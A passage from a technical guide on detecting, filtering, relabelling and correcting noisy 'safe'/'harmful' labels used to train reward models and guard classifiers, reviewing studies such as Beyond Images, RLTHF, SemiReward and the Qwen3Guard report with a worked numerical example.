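where $m$ is the miss rate. A team can train a classifier on the noisy labels and look at the texts that it most confidently calls harmful. If the classifier gives these a 0.94 probability of a "harmful" label, the estimated miss rate is 6%.

Harm data contain anchor points, such as explicit threats, but these are also the responses that a labeller finds easiest. The running example's labeller misses only 5.7% of the harmful responses outside medicine but 70% of the medical ones. Anchor points from outside medicine would therefore give a miss rate of 6% or less and would not reveal the much higher rate on medical responses. Disputed responses cannot be anchor points, because nobody can be certain of their class.

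### How badly the estimates fail outside images

Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, tested three ways of estimating the transition matrix on text and tabular data. One used anchor points, one was confident learning, and the third, HOC, solves the same kind of neighbour equations as Docta. They measured the error of an estimated matrix $\hat T$ for $K$ classes as

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i,j}\big|T_{ij} - \hat T_{ij}\big|.$$

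For harm labels, this error is the average of the errors in the estimated miss rate and false-alarm rate. Earlier papers reported errors of around 0.05 on CIFAR-10. With a similar amount of noise (about 30%), the error on text and tabular data was above 0.05 in 83% of the tests and above 0.1 in 57%.

An error of 0.1 is large for harm labels. In the running example, a team might estimate a miss rate of 20% instead of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 5%. With 30.5% of examples labeled "harmful", it would conclude that 1,619 labels were wrong, when the true number is 650. A program that flagged that many would flag at least 969 correct labels.

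*Beyond Images* attributes the poor estimates to uninformative features. A text embedding contains traces of common words such as "the" and "is", and ordinary cosine similarity gives these the same weight as every other feature. In the paper's three-feature example, one text has the embedding (1, 0, 1) and belongs to class 1, and another has (0, 1, 0) and belongs to class 2. A third text, (0.8, 1, 0.7), has a similarity of 0.73 to the first and 0.69 to the second, so its nearest neighbour puts it in class 1. If the last feature is mostly irrelevant and gets a weight of 0.1, the similarities become 0.64 and 0.77, and the text moves to class 2.

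The proposed remedy finds such weights without any clean labels:

1. Transform the embeddings so that their features are no longer correlated with one another.
2. Measure how much each new feature reveals about the noisy labels, using a form of mutual information.
3. Give the less informative features less weight in the similarity.
4. Find the nearest neighbours again and solve HOC's equations.

Noisy labels can guide the weighting because class-dependent noise affects all features equally. For one measure based on total variation, the noise multiplies every feature's score by $1 - m - f$, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With the running example's rates, all scores shrink to 85% of their clean values and their order stays the same.

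One of the text datasets was Jigsaw, a collection of about 160,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the estimation error after the researchers injected different amounts of noise. The last column shows the error a team would get by assuming every label was correct.

| Average noise rate | HOC | HOC with reweighted features | Assuming no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.11 |
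| 20% | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.40 |

Reweighting helped at every level. But at 11%, the level closest to the running example, HOC alone was worse than assuming no errors, and the reweighted version was only slightly better. Part of the problem may be that the original labels, which served as the reference, already contained errors, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. If 20% were wrong to begin with, flipping 10% at random would bring the total to 26%, and a correct estimate of 26% would look badly wrong when compared with 10%.

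The remedy also improved the estimates on the other three text datasets, but only when it included the first step, because reweighting the original features made little difference. On news articles with heavy noise, a classifier reached 85.0% accuracy when its training loss was corrected with the improved matrix, compared with 82.2% with HOC's matrix.

All of the injected noise was class-dependent, and the remedy could backfire with a real labeller whose errors also depend on tone. If the labeller tends to mark polite answers as safe, tone will predict the noisy labels well and get a high weight. Polite dangerous answers will then move closer to polite safe ones, which makes it harder to find the dangerous answers that were labelled safe.

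Goswami and colleagues judged neighbour methods more favourably. Of the four detectors they compared, SimiFeat, which checks each example's label against those of its nearest neighbours, was the best overall at finding injected errors. It scored a weighted F1 of 77.7 on a hate-speech dataset with randomly flipped labels. However, weighted F1 also counts correct labels left unflagged, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 75.8 when averaged over noise rates of 2%, 10% and 40%.

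Removing the labels that SimiFeat flagged raised the final hate-speech classifier's F1 score from 71.3 to 73.2 when labels had been flipped at random, but lowered it from 68.5 to 63.1 when the errors depended on the text.

### Random flips and human mistakes

Small-loss selection relies on a model learning correct labels before wrong ones. This is more likely when labels are flipped at random than when the same mistake recurs on similar texts, because the model can learn a recurring mistake as easily as a correct rule.

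Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied this difference by building noise out of people's real disagreements. They had three methods:

- "Dissenting label" replaces randomly chosen final labels with labels that some annotator had given instead.
- "Dissenting worker" picks one annotator at random and substitutes all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones. It then repeats this with other annotators until enough labels are wrong.
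- "Crowd majority" replaces expert labels with the majority verdict of less expert annotators.

They applied all three to TweetNLP, a set of tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech. They fine-tuned a pre-trained language model, DeBERTa, on the noisy labels at error rates of up to 20%. Its accuracy on clean test labels stayed high with random or class-dependent flips, but fell steadily as the more realistic kinds of human noise increased.

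A noisy test set can hide this damage. In the crowd-majority version, about 20% of the labels differed from the experts'. The trained model matched the crowd's labels on 89.3% of the test words but the experts' labels on 82.0%. It had learned some of the crowd's mistakes, which counted as correct when it was scored against the crowd's labels. If a harm labeller makes the same mistakes in training and test data, a reward model can likewise look more accurate than it is.

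Loss was still useful for finding label errors. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on the training data, calculated its loss on labels it had not trained on, and flagged those with the highest loss. The table compares this method with confident learning when both flag the same number of labels.

| Dataset and source of errors | Share of labels wrong | Confident learning: flags that were errors | Highest loss: flags that were errors |
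|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP, dissenting annotators | 5% | 36% | 65% |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences), dissenting annotators | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| TweetNLP, crowd majority | 20% | 44% | 47% |
| IMDB film reviews, existing errors | Unknown | 41% | 68% |
| Amazon reviews, existing errors | Unknown | 51% | 64% |

In the first three rows, the number of flags equals the number of wrong labels, so each percentage is also the share of errors that the method found. Random checking would have been right 5% of the time in the first row and 20% in the third. Ranking by loss was therefore 13 times as good as chance at finding dissenting annotators' errors, but only 2.4 times as good at finding errors the crowd shared. When one model labels a whole dataset, its errors are more like the crowd's shared errors.

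The comparison is unfair to confident learning, which ran on much smaller models. When the researchers applied it to an ensemble of three fine-tuned language models, it flagged almost the same labels as the ensemble's loss did. Most of the gain therefore came from the better model, and a team with a good pre-trained model may not need a more elaborate filtering rule.

The figures for reviews also include ambiguous cases. Five crowd workers read each flagged review, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. Of the 1,310 IMDB reviews that confident learning had flagged, 541 had labels that counted as errors, but at least three workers agreed on the same new label for only 183 of those.

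### Choosing pseudo-labels by confidence

Semi-supervised learning starts with a few human labels and many unlabelled examples. The model labels the rest itself, and these labels are called pseudo-labels. FixMatch, a well-known method for images, decides which ones to use by a fixed confidence threshold:

1. Train the model on the human labels.
2. Show it a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled picture and take its most probable class as the pseudo-label.
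3. If the probability of that class is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, train the model to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Otherwise, skip the picture for now.

The loss on a batch of $B$ unlabelled examples is

$$L_U = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[p_i > \tau]\; H\big(\hat y_i, f(\Omega(x_i))\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence, $\hat y_i$ the pseudo-label, $\Omega(x_i)$ the heavily altered copy, $f$ the model and $H$ the cross-entropy. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[p_i > \tau]$ is 1 if the confidence passes the threshold and 0 if not.

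The alterations in steps 2 and 3 can make a harm label wrong. A flipped and recoloured picture of a cat still shows a cat, but deleting "not" from "do not take these together" can turn a warning into dangerous advice. A team would have to check that its paraphrases change neither the topic nor whether the text is harmful.

A fixed threshold can also leave out most of a difficult class. If the model is usually 97% confident about safe responses and 85% confident about harmful ones, a threshold of 0.95 keeps mostly "safe" labels. *SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes how later methods deal with this. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes that the model finds hard, and FreeMatch adjusts thresholds as the model learns. SoftMatch keeps less confident examples but gives them smaller weights.

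These changes let more harmful examples through, but they all rely on the model's confidence. If the model assigns a 99% probability that polite medical advice is safe, that label will pass every threshold. Training on it then makes the model more confident, a problem known as confirmation bias.

### A learned scorer of label quality

*SemiReward* replaces the confidence threshold with a small network that reads an example together with its proposed label and scores the label. This is similar to the error predictor that a team can fit to its audit, except that the scorer learns during training:

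1. A second small network, the generator, proposes labels for the human-labelled examples. Its proposals are almost random at first and gradually improve, so the scorer sees both good and bad labels.
2. The scorer learns to predict how close each proposal is to the human label. The target is half the cosine similarity plus 0.5, which is 1 for a correct definite label and 0.5 for a wrong one.
3. After the first tenth of training, the main model uses only pseudo-labels whose predicted score is above the average.
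4. The scorer continues to learn from a random tenth of the human labels and the accepted pseudo-labels.

The paper tested the scorer on news topics, Yahoo questions and Yelp reviews, with 40 to 2,000 human labels per dataset. Adding the scorer to three existing selection methods lowered the error rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average improvement per setting ranged from 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. On news topics with 200 human labels, for example, FlexMatch's error rate fell from 12.1% to 11.1%.

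Harm is a harder test than news topics because it often depends on details that don't affect a text's topic. Step 4 also treats accepted pseudo-labels as true, so an early mistake can change the scorer. For harm labels, it would be safer to train the scorer only on labels that people have checked, including many from categories where the labeller is weak.

### When a separate language model supplies the labels

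FixMatch filters labels using the confidence of the same model that produced them. In safety fine-tuning, the harm labels usually come from another model, so the reward model's confidence has a different meaning. If the reward model gives a label a low probability, the two models disagree, which is some evidence of an error. This evidence is stronger if the reward model has not yet trained on the other model's labels, because after training it may have learned to repeat them.

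A separate labeller also does not improve as the reward model trains. FixMatch can revise a pseudo-label at the next training step, but an incorrect harm label remains until someone changes it.

Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, designed a method for this situation, called LG-CoTrain. It keeps every label and gives the doubtful ones less influence:

1. A language model labels the unlabelled texts.
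2. Two classifiers train on different halves of a small human-labelled set. After each pass, both record the probability they give to the language model's label on every text.
3. For each text and classifier, the method calculates the average of these probabilities, $c$, and their standard deviation, $v$.
4. Both classifiers start afresh and train on the language model's labels. One weights each example by the other's $c + v$, and the other by the first one's $c - v$. The method updates the weights after every pass.
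5. Both classifiers finish with another round of training on their human labels.

If both classifiers have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on some text, one trains on it with a weight of 0.9 and the other with a weight of 0.1. This makes them learn different things from uncertain examples, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

LG-CoTrain ranked first among 14 methods on five datasets of reviews, news topics and questions. On four of the five, it also beat the language models that had supplied the labels. A trained classifier can therefore be more accurate than its labeller, at least if it also has some reliable human labels.

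The early comparison with human labels could help with clustered errors. If the human-labelled set contains enough bad medical advice, both classifiers may initially assign a low probability to the labeller's "safe" labels on such advice. That probability can rise in step 4, however, because the classifiers are now training on those labels. If the probability assigned to a wrong label starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, its average is already 0.55. A team that tries the method on harm labels should test whether keeping the weights fixed after step 3 works better.

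In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first compared a language model's labeling mistakes with artificial ones. They had Llama-3-70B label semantic relationships in the SemEval dataset, and about half of its labels were wrong. When they flipped labels artificially at the same overall rate, every class had an error rate close to 50%. Llama's error rate varied widely between classes, and its mistakes reflected real relationships between the classes. Other language models showed similar patterns of confusion.

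The method, SiDyP, still uses neighbours but can delay choosing a label. It first sets aside the labels that look suspicious during training, then compares each text with its neighbours among the rest. If the neighbours strongly favour one class, SiDyP accepts it. Otherwise it keeps several candidate labels with weights, and a second model gradually shifts the weights towards the candidates it predicts. Across four tasks and five language models, SiDyP improved a BERT classifier by about 7% on average and beat five existing methods for noisy labels.

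That is better evidence than a test on random flips, because the errors came from real language models. But SiDyP loses some of its advantage when the only classes are "safe" and "harmful", because the neighbours can't narrow a long list of classes to two plausible candidates. Clusters of wrong labels, such as the medical ones, can still cause it to choose the wrong class.

### Trying an image method on harm labels

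None of these text studies tested on mistakes made by an actual harm labeller, so a team has to test a method on its own data. The 900 checked labels from the running example's audit are enough for a first trial.

1. **Set aside a clean test set.** Put about 500 of the checked labels aside before choosing any settings, and use the other 400 for tuning. Keep near-copies of a response in the same part. The method must not change or remove anything in the test set.
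2. **Check the embedding.** Pick 100 responses from the tuning part and find the two nearest neighbours of each in the whole dataset. Have people label the neighbours as well, since most of them will be unchecked. Count how often all three have the same true label. With 30% harmful responses, three random ones would agree 37% of the time, so a figure near that means the embedding is useless for this purpose. Do the count separately for medicine and other difficult categories, and include some pairs that differ by a single crucial word.
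3. **Test on realistic errors.** Start with the labeller's real mistakes, which the audit has already found. If there are too few, ask a weaker labeller or a less experienced annotator to label the checked tuning responses, and substitute the labels that differ from the human verdict. Then repeat the test with the same number of random flips. A method that finds most of the flips but few of the realistic errors depends on noise that the team does not have.
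4. **Compare it with something simple.** Rank the labels by the loss of a fine-tuned language model and check the same number from the top. Include random checking too. For each method, report the share of flags that are errors and the share of errors that it flags, because a single score can make a useless detector look good.
5. **Train with and without the method.** Fit one reward model on the original labels and one on the treated labels, then compare their misses and false alarms on the clean test set. Look at each harm category separately, and weight the results if the audit oversampled some of them.

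About 45 of the 500 test labels will be wrong. If a method flags 27 of those 45, or 60%, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 73%, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The team should check more labels before choosing between methods that score 55% and 65%. If neither clearly beats ranking by loss, the simpler method is the better choice.

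## Choosing what to do with uncertain labels

Once a team has ranked its labels by confidence, it has to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. Dropping them is the simplest choice, but most of them may be correct.

| Choice | When it helps | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | Errors are rare and scattered | Nothing | The reward model learns any clustered errors |
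| Drop it | Data are plentiful and nobody can check the label | Correct labels go too | Some kinds of response almost vanish from the data |
| Lower its weight | Confidence ranks the labels well but is poorly calibrated | Slower learning from hard cases | Many wrong labels with low weights still outvote a few correct ones |
| Soften it | Confidence is well calibrated | Clean labels for calibration | A confident mistake stays almost as harmful as before |
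| Send it to a person or a stronger labeller | The new label is more reliable than the old one | Money and time | The new labeller makes the same mistakes, or the policy leaves the case open |
| Give it a class of its own | Reasonable policies differ on the case | A third class to define and learn | The class fills up with ordinary errors |

In the running example, 500 labels have low confidence, 1,500 are in the middle group and 8,000 have high confidence. If we assume for now that people relabel perfectly, the choices compare as follows.

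| Action | Labels left | Wrong | Share wrong | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% | 0 |
| Flip the low group | 10,000 | 770 | 7.7% | 0 |
| Drop the low group | 9,500 | 460 | 4.8% | 0 |
| Drop the low and middle groups | 8,000 | 160 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Relabel the low group | 10,000 | 460 | 4.6% | 500 |
| Relabel the low and middle groups | 10,000 | 160 | 1.6% | 2,000 |

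Keeping only the high group removes 490 wrong labels but also 1,510 correct ones. Flipping the labels in the low group introduces more errors than it fixes, because 62% of those labels are correct. Relabelling is most efficient in the low group, where people find one error in every 2.6 checks, compared with one in 5 in the middle group and one in 50 in the high group.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabeled 10% of the 2,000 doubtful cases, the final error rate would be 3.6% instead of 1.6%. Relabeling with a stronger model helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels it replaces, which are 62% accurate in the low group, 80% in the middle group and 98% in the high group. A model that is right 90% of the time would therefore improve the labels in the two doubtful groups but make those in the high group less accurate.

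### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A team that considers misses worse than false alarms, or the reverse, needs a separate confidence threshold for each label. Let $c$ be the confidence in a label, $C$ the cost of leaving it in the data if it is wrong, and $r$ the cost of a reliable human check. Checking is worthwhile when the expected cost of the error exceeds the cost of the check:

$$(1-c)\,C > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 1 - \frac{r}{C}.$$

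If the penalty is 10 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a check, the team should check "safe" labels with less than 95% confidence and "harmful" labels with less than 75%. We can see the effect by dividing the confidence groups by label.

| Group | "Safe" labels | Wrong | "Harmful" labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,100 | 110 (1.8%) | 1,900 | 50 (2.6%) |
| Middle | 650 | 130 (20%) | 850 | 170 (20%) |
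| Low | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 | 130 (43%) |

Both kinds of label in the middle group are 80% accurate, but only the "safe" ones are worth checking. These are the total costs of five plans:

| What people check | Checks | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Low group | 500 | 250 | 2,840 | 3,090 |
| Low and middle groups | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
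| Low group and middle "safe" labels | 1,150 | 575 | 1,540 | 2,115 |
| The same, plus high-confidence medical "safe" labels | 1,550 | 775 | 540 | 1,315 |

The last row assumes, as before, that 400 of the high-confidence "safe" labels are medical and 100 of those are wrong. The medical labels' true accuracy is then 75%, well below the 95% threshold, so checking them saves far more than refining the thresholds does.

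The penalties assigned to misses and checks are guesses, so a team should test whether its plan still holds under different ones. Here, the middle "safe" labels are worth checking as long as the penalty for a miss is more than five times the penalty for a check.

It is better to check labels before using these error penalties to change them. Changing a middle-group "safe" label to "harmful" would lower the expected penalty from 2.0 to 1.6, even though the original label is probably right. A reward model trained on such changes would learn that many harmless responses are harmful. The team can instead keep its best estimate of the truth in the labels and penalize harm more heavily when it designs the reward.

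### Sending doubtful labels to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested how much a small number of well-chosen human labels can improve a dataset of response pairs. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o picks the better response in each pair, and a reward model trains on those choices.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
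3. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the rejected response, the method flips the label automatically. People label the pairs just above.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels nearer the top of the ranking. The method leaves out many of the doubtful machine labels in between.
5. The new reward model ranks the pairs again for the next round.

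On HH-RLHF, agreement with the dataset's human preferences rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7%. Xu and colleagues also tried sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to people. Per human label, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

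Choosing the right pairs was not enough. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same amount of human work, about the same as with no human labels. A few hundred corrections can have little effect if thousands of similar wrong labels stay in the data at full weight.

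The quality of the first labeller mattered less once people had checked the doubtful pairs. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF, but only 0.4 points behind after people had labelled 10%. This gives a team with a limited budget a reason to pay for human checks before a stronger labeller.

The experiment used the datasets' existing labels in place of human reviewers, and also as the reference for the test. Real reviewers who see only the hardest cases may make more mistakes. The 89.6% is unusually high for HH-RLHF. In another study of the dataset, described below, reward models reached only about 71% on the original validation labels, so the two studies probably used different selections of pairs.

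Clustered errors, such as the medical ones in the running example, could still escape this method, because the reward model would learn them and rank them near the top. Xu and colleagues have people check some pairs from the top, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, which would be fewer than ten in 10,000 labels. A team should set aside part of its human review budget to check a larger random sample of confident labels from each harm category.

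### Softening labels

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1. If a "harmful" label is 62% likely to be correct, its soft version is 0.62, and a "safe" label with the same confidence becomes 0.38. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability of harm $p$ equals the target $q$. The sigmoid turns the model's score into $p$, and each training step pushes that score in proportion to $q - p$.

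Suppose the model currently gives the response a 0.50 probability of harm. A hard "harmful" label pushes the score up with a strength of 0.50, and the soft label of 0.62 pushes it up with a strength of 0.12. Giving the hard label a weight of 0.24 would produce the same push at this point, but the weighted label would keep pushing the probability towards 1, while the soft label stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.62.

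Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example of training on harm labels expressed as probabilities. A language model read pairs of responses and estimated the probability that each was the less harmful. Training on these probabilities gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated.

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and lost that advantage. *Constitutional AI* therefore limited them to a fixed range. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, while policies trained without a limit gave more extreme responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$ between the two responses, and a target of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.41. The limit keeps the direction of each preference but discards most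 of its strength, since 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.60. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison, so its use of 40–60% is not enough reason to copy that range. A team with a clean set can calibrate the probabilities on it instead.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of soft labels on HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and, for each pair, averaged the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models favoured the rejected response. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest average, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest group.

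The researchers then trained new reward models on one tenth of the pairs at a time. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the lowest 20% made those pairs about as useful as normal data. Flipping worked because most of those labels were probably wrong, unlike the labels in the low group of the running example.

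The soft label is $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average score difference. A difference of 2 gives a target of 0.88, a difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12, which reverses the preference. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to compare the resulting policies with one trained on the original labels, on 100 harmful prompts. The policy trained with soft labels won 69, tied 24 and lost 7, and the one trained by flipping the labels with the lowest differences won 66, tied 24 and lost 10. These results are good evidence that changing suspicious labels helps, but 100 prompts are too few to show whether softening works better than flipping. On helpfulness prompts, softening won 24 and lost 16, while flipping won 20 and lost 20.

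Soft labels do not help with confident mistakes. If a labeller is 99% sure that a dangerous medical answer is safe, softening changes the target only from 0 to 0.01. To correct this, the team would have to calibrate medical labels separately, which would move the target for the high-confidence medical "safe" labels in the example to about 0.25.

### A separate class for disputed cases

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how a guard model learned its "controversial" class without people having to label every disputed case:

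1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one becomes strict and the other loose.
3. Run both models on B. Where their verdicts conflict, label the example "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Split the data again and use models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher.

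The description of the procedure is inconsistent. In a preliminary test, doubling the number of safe examples made the model more permissive, but the procedure assigns the extra safe examples to the strict model. A team copying the procedure should check on its own clean set which of the two models is stricter.

After training, the guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The table compares F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter model before the label correction in step 5. The averages are simple means of the published scores.

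| Test set | Without the class | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| **Average of all seven prompt sets** | **85.8** | **85.6** | **85.1** |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest (responses) | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Think (responses with reasoning) | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
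| **Average of all seven response sets** | **82.2** | **83.1** | **81.1** |

On prompts, neither mode beats the ordinary two-class model on average. Choosing the better mode for each test set raises the average to 89.4, and the report's main averages rely on this choice, made after the scores were known. A team would get this gain only if it knew in advance which mode fits its policy, which is a reasonable condition because it can compare the modes on its own clean set. On responses, the strict mode gains one point on average, mostly from the set with reasoning.

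Correcting the labels in step 5 added another 0.5 points on responses in strict mode and 0.8 in loose mode. But the XSTest score fell from 93.7 to 92.4 in loose mode.

The "controversial" class contains responses whose verdict changes with the model's training mix, which are not quite the same as the responses people disagree about. If both models have learned to accept politely worded medical errors, those errors remain "safe". A response that is difficult to judge may become "controversial" even though the policy gives a clear answer. A team should therefore have people read a sample of the class before treating it as genuine dispute.

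When training a reward model, a team can count controversial responses as harmful for one product and safe for another without labelling them again. If the team has no policy on them yet, it can leave them out of training or give them a target of 0.5.

### What disappears when a team drops labels

Filters tend to remove borderline responses, because labellers are least certain about them. The reward model learns from clear refusals and explicit threats but learns little about, for instance, how much detail about a medicine is too much. It still has to score borderline responses during reinforcement learning, and those scores will be rough extrapolations from easier cases.

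Filtering can even raise the error rate in a category where the labeller is already weak. Suppose the labeller in the running example gave high confidence to 100 of its 140 medical misses but to only 15 of its 60 correct "harmful" labels on medical responses. If the team keeps only the high-confidence labels, the overall error rate falls from 6.5% to 2%, but the miss rate among the remaining harmful medical responses rises from 70% to 87%.

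Dialects and in-group speech are also at risk. Chochlakis and colleagues tested their label-checking prompts on sentences containing slurs that some LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Each sentence had two harm labels, one assuming that the author belonged to the group and one assuming that the author did not. The language models reproduced the outsider labels more reliably, so a filter based on those prompts would probably reject more of the labels that reflect the group's own use of the words. The evaluation set had only 84 examples, but the result is a good reason to check coverage by dialect wherever a team has that information.

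### Whether hard examples help or hurt

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that hard examples often damage training, which suggests that dropping them would do little harm. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To identify hard pairs, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and looked for pairs with a high loss under the model trained on the other half. On the UltraFeedback dataset, including the harder half of the pairs lowered the policy's win rate by 9.4%.

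Wrong labels did not seem to be the main reason. When the researchers flipped the hardest 40% of labels in a smaller, cleaner dataset, performance still dropped. Most of those labels were therefore probably correct, but a large minority could still have been wrong. If 30% of those labels had been wrong, flipping them would have raised their error rate to 70%.

Larger models benefited from more of the hard examples. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed the capacity of smaller models. A cutoff chosen for a small model could discard examples that a larger one would benefit from.

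Two results from the other studies also favour keeping some hard examples. Wang and colleagues found that training on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences did not produce the best reward model, because the model overfitted. Xu and colleagues made their largest gains by correcting hard pairs and repeating them. Together, the results suggest that hard examples are most useful when their labels are reliable and the model is large enough to learn from them. None of these experiments isolated difficult harm labels, so a team should try several cutoffs with the model it plans to use.

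### Checking what the filter has done

**Coverage by category and label.** In the example, the filter keeps 80% of all labels. Suppose it keeps 420 of the 600 medical labels, or 70%, which looks only slightly low. If it keeps only 20 of the 80 medical "harmful" labels, coverage of that group is 25%, and the team has lost most of its examples of bad medical advice. The team should keep or relabel such a group even if that raises the overall error rate.

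People should check a random sample of the labels the filter removed. Of the 2,000 labels outside the high group, 490 are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about 49 errors, with a 95% interval of 19–31% for the error rate. Reviewers should also note the topic, the dialect and whether the policy determines the correct label. If most of the dropped labels in one category are correct, the filter is removing that category rather than its errors. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest showing a flagged text again to its original annotator, who can then correct a mistake or confirm an unusual view.

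Their experiments also show why both dropping and correcting labels need testing. On the larger of two emotion datasets, a classifier trained without the flagged labels matched the original F1 score of 0.652, while one trained on automatically corrected labels fell to 0.642. On the smaller dataset, the score fell from 0.689 to 0.679 with dropping and to 0.680 with correcting. Scores rose slightly only when the method had also corrected the test labels, which makes that comparison less convincing.

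Removing labels can change a model's behaviour simply because the dataset is smaller. A team should therefore train one model on all the labels, one on the filtered set, and one on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, then compare them on the same clean test data.

*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) compared filtering harmful responses out of fine-tuning data with removing the same number of responses at random. When 25% of the responses were harmful, a Llama 2 model trained on all the data gave harmful answers to 39.9% of test questions. Random removal lowered this to 37.9%, and the filter lowered it to 28.8%. Training on less data could therefore account for about 2 of the 11 percentage points by which the filter reduced harmful answers. When 10% of the responses were harmful, random removal accounted for 2.4 of the 7.6 points.

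For harm labels, the control should also drop as many labels from each class as the filter does. In the running example, the filter removes 12% of the "safe" labels and 38% of the "harmful" ones, so the share of "harmful" labels falls from 30.5% to 23.8%. That shift alone could make a reward model more lenient. If the team drops 850 "safe" and 1,150 "harmful" labels at random, any remaining difference between the models comes from which labels the filter removed. The team should repeat the random draw several times, because a single draw may remove an important group.

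## Training a reward model on labels that remain noisy

Relabelling and filtering rarely remove every error. In the running example, 160 wrong labels remain even if people check all 2,000 doubtful labels. The team can limit the damage by changing how the reward model learns from labels. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much the team has to know about the errors.

### Correcting the loss

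Let $L_1$ be the loss of the reward model's score against the label "harmful" and $L_0$ its loss against "safe". Ordinary training uses $L_1$ for every response labeled "harmful", including safe responses labeled that way by mistake. Loss correction replaces $L_1$ with $C_1$ when the observed label is "harmful" and $L_0$ with $C_0$ when it is "safe", so that the effects of label errors cancel out on average.

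With a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, a harmful response gets a "harmful" label with probability $1-m$ and a "safe" one with probability $m$. A safe response gets them with probabilities $f$ and $1-f$. In each case, the average of the new losses should equal the loss against the true label:

$$\begin{aligned}(1-m)\,C_1 + m\,C_0 &= L_1,\\ f\,C_1 + (1-f)\,C_0 &= L_0.\end{aligned}$$

If $m + f < 1$, these equations have one solution:

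$$C_1 = \frac{(1-f)L_1 - mL_0}{1-m-f}, \qquad C_0 = \frac{(1-m)L_0 - fL_1}{1-m-f}.$$

With the running example's rates of 10% and 5%, an observed "harmful" label costs $1.118L_1 - 0.118L_0$ and an observed "safe" label costs $1.059L_0 - 0.059L_1$. We can check the average for harmful responses, 90% of which get the correct label:

$$0.90\,(1.118L_1 - 0.118L_0) + 0.10\,(1.059L_0 - 0.059L_1) = L_1,$$

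apart from rounding. The same sum for safe responses, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, gives $L_0$. In their work on CleanRM, Pan and colleagues prove that this also holds when every text has its own pair of error rates.

Ordinary training pushed the score of a plainly harmful response down from 0.99 towards 0.90. The correction removes this distortion, because the average corrected loss is lower at 0.99 (0.01) than at 0.90 (0.11).

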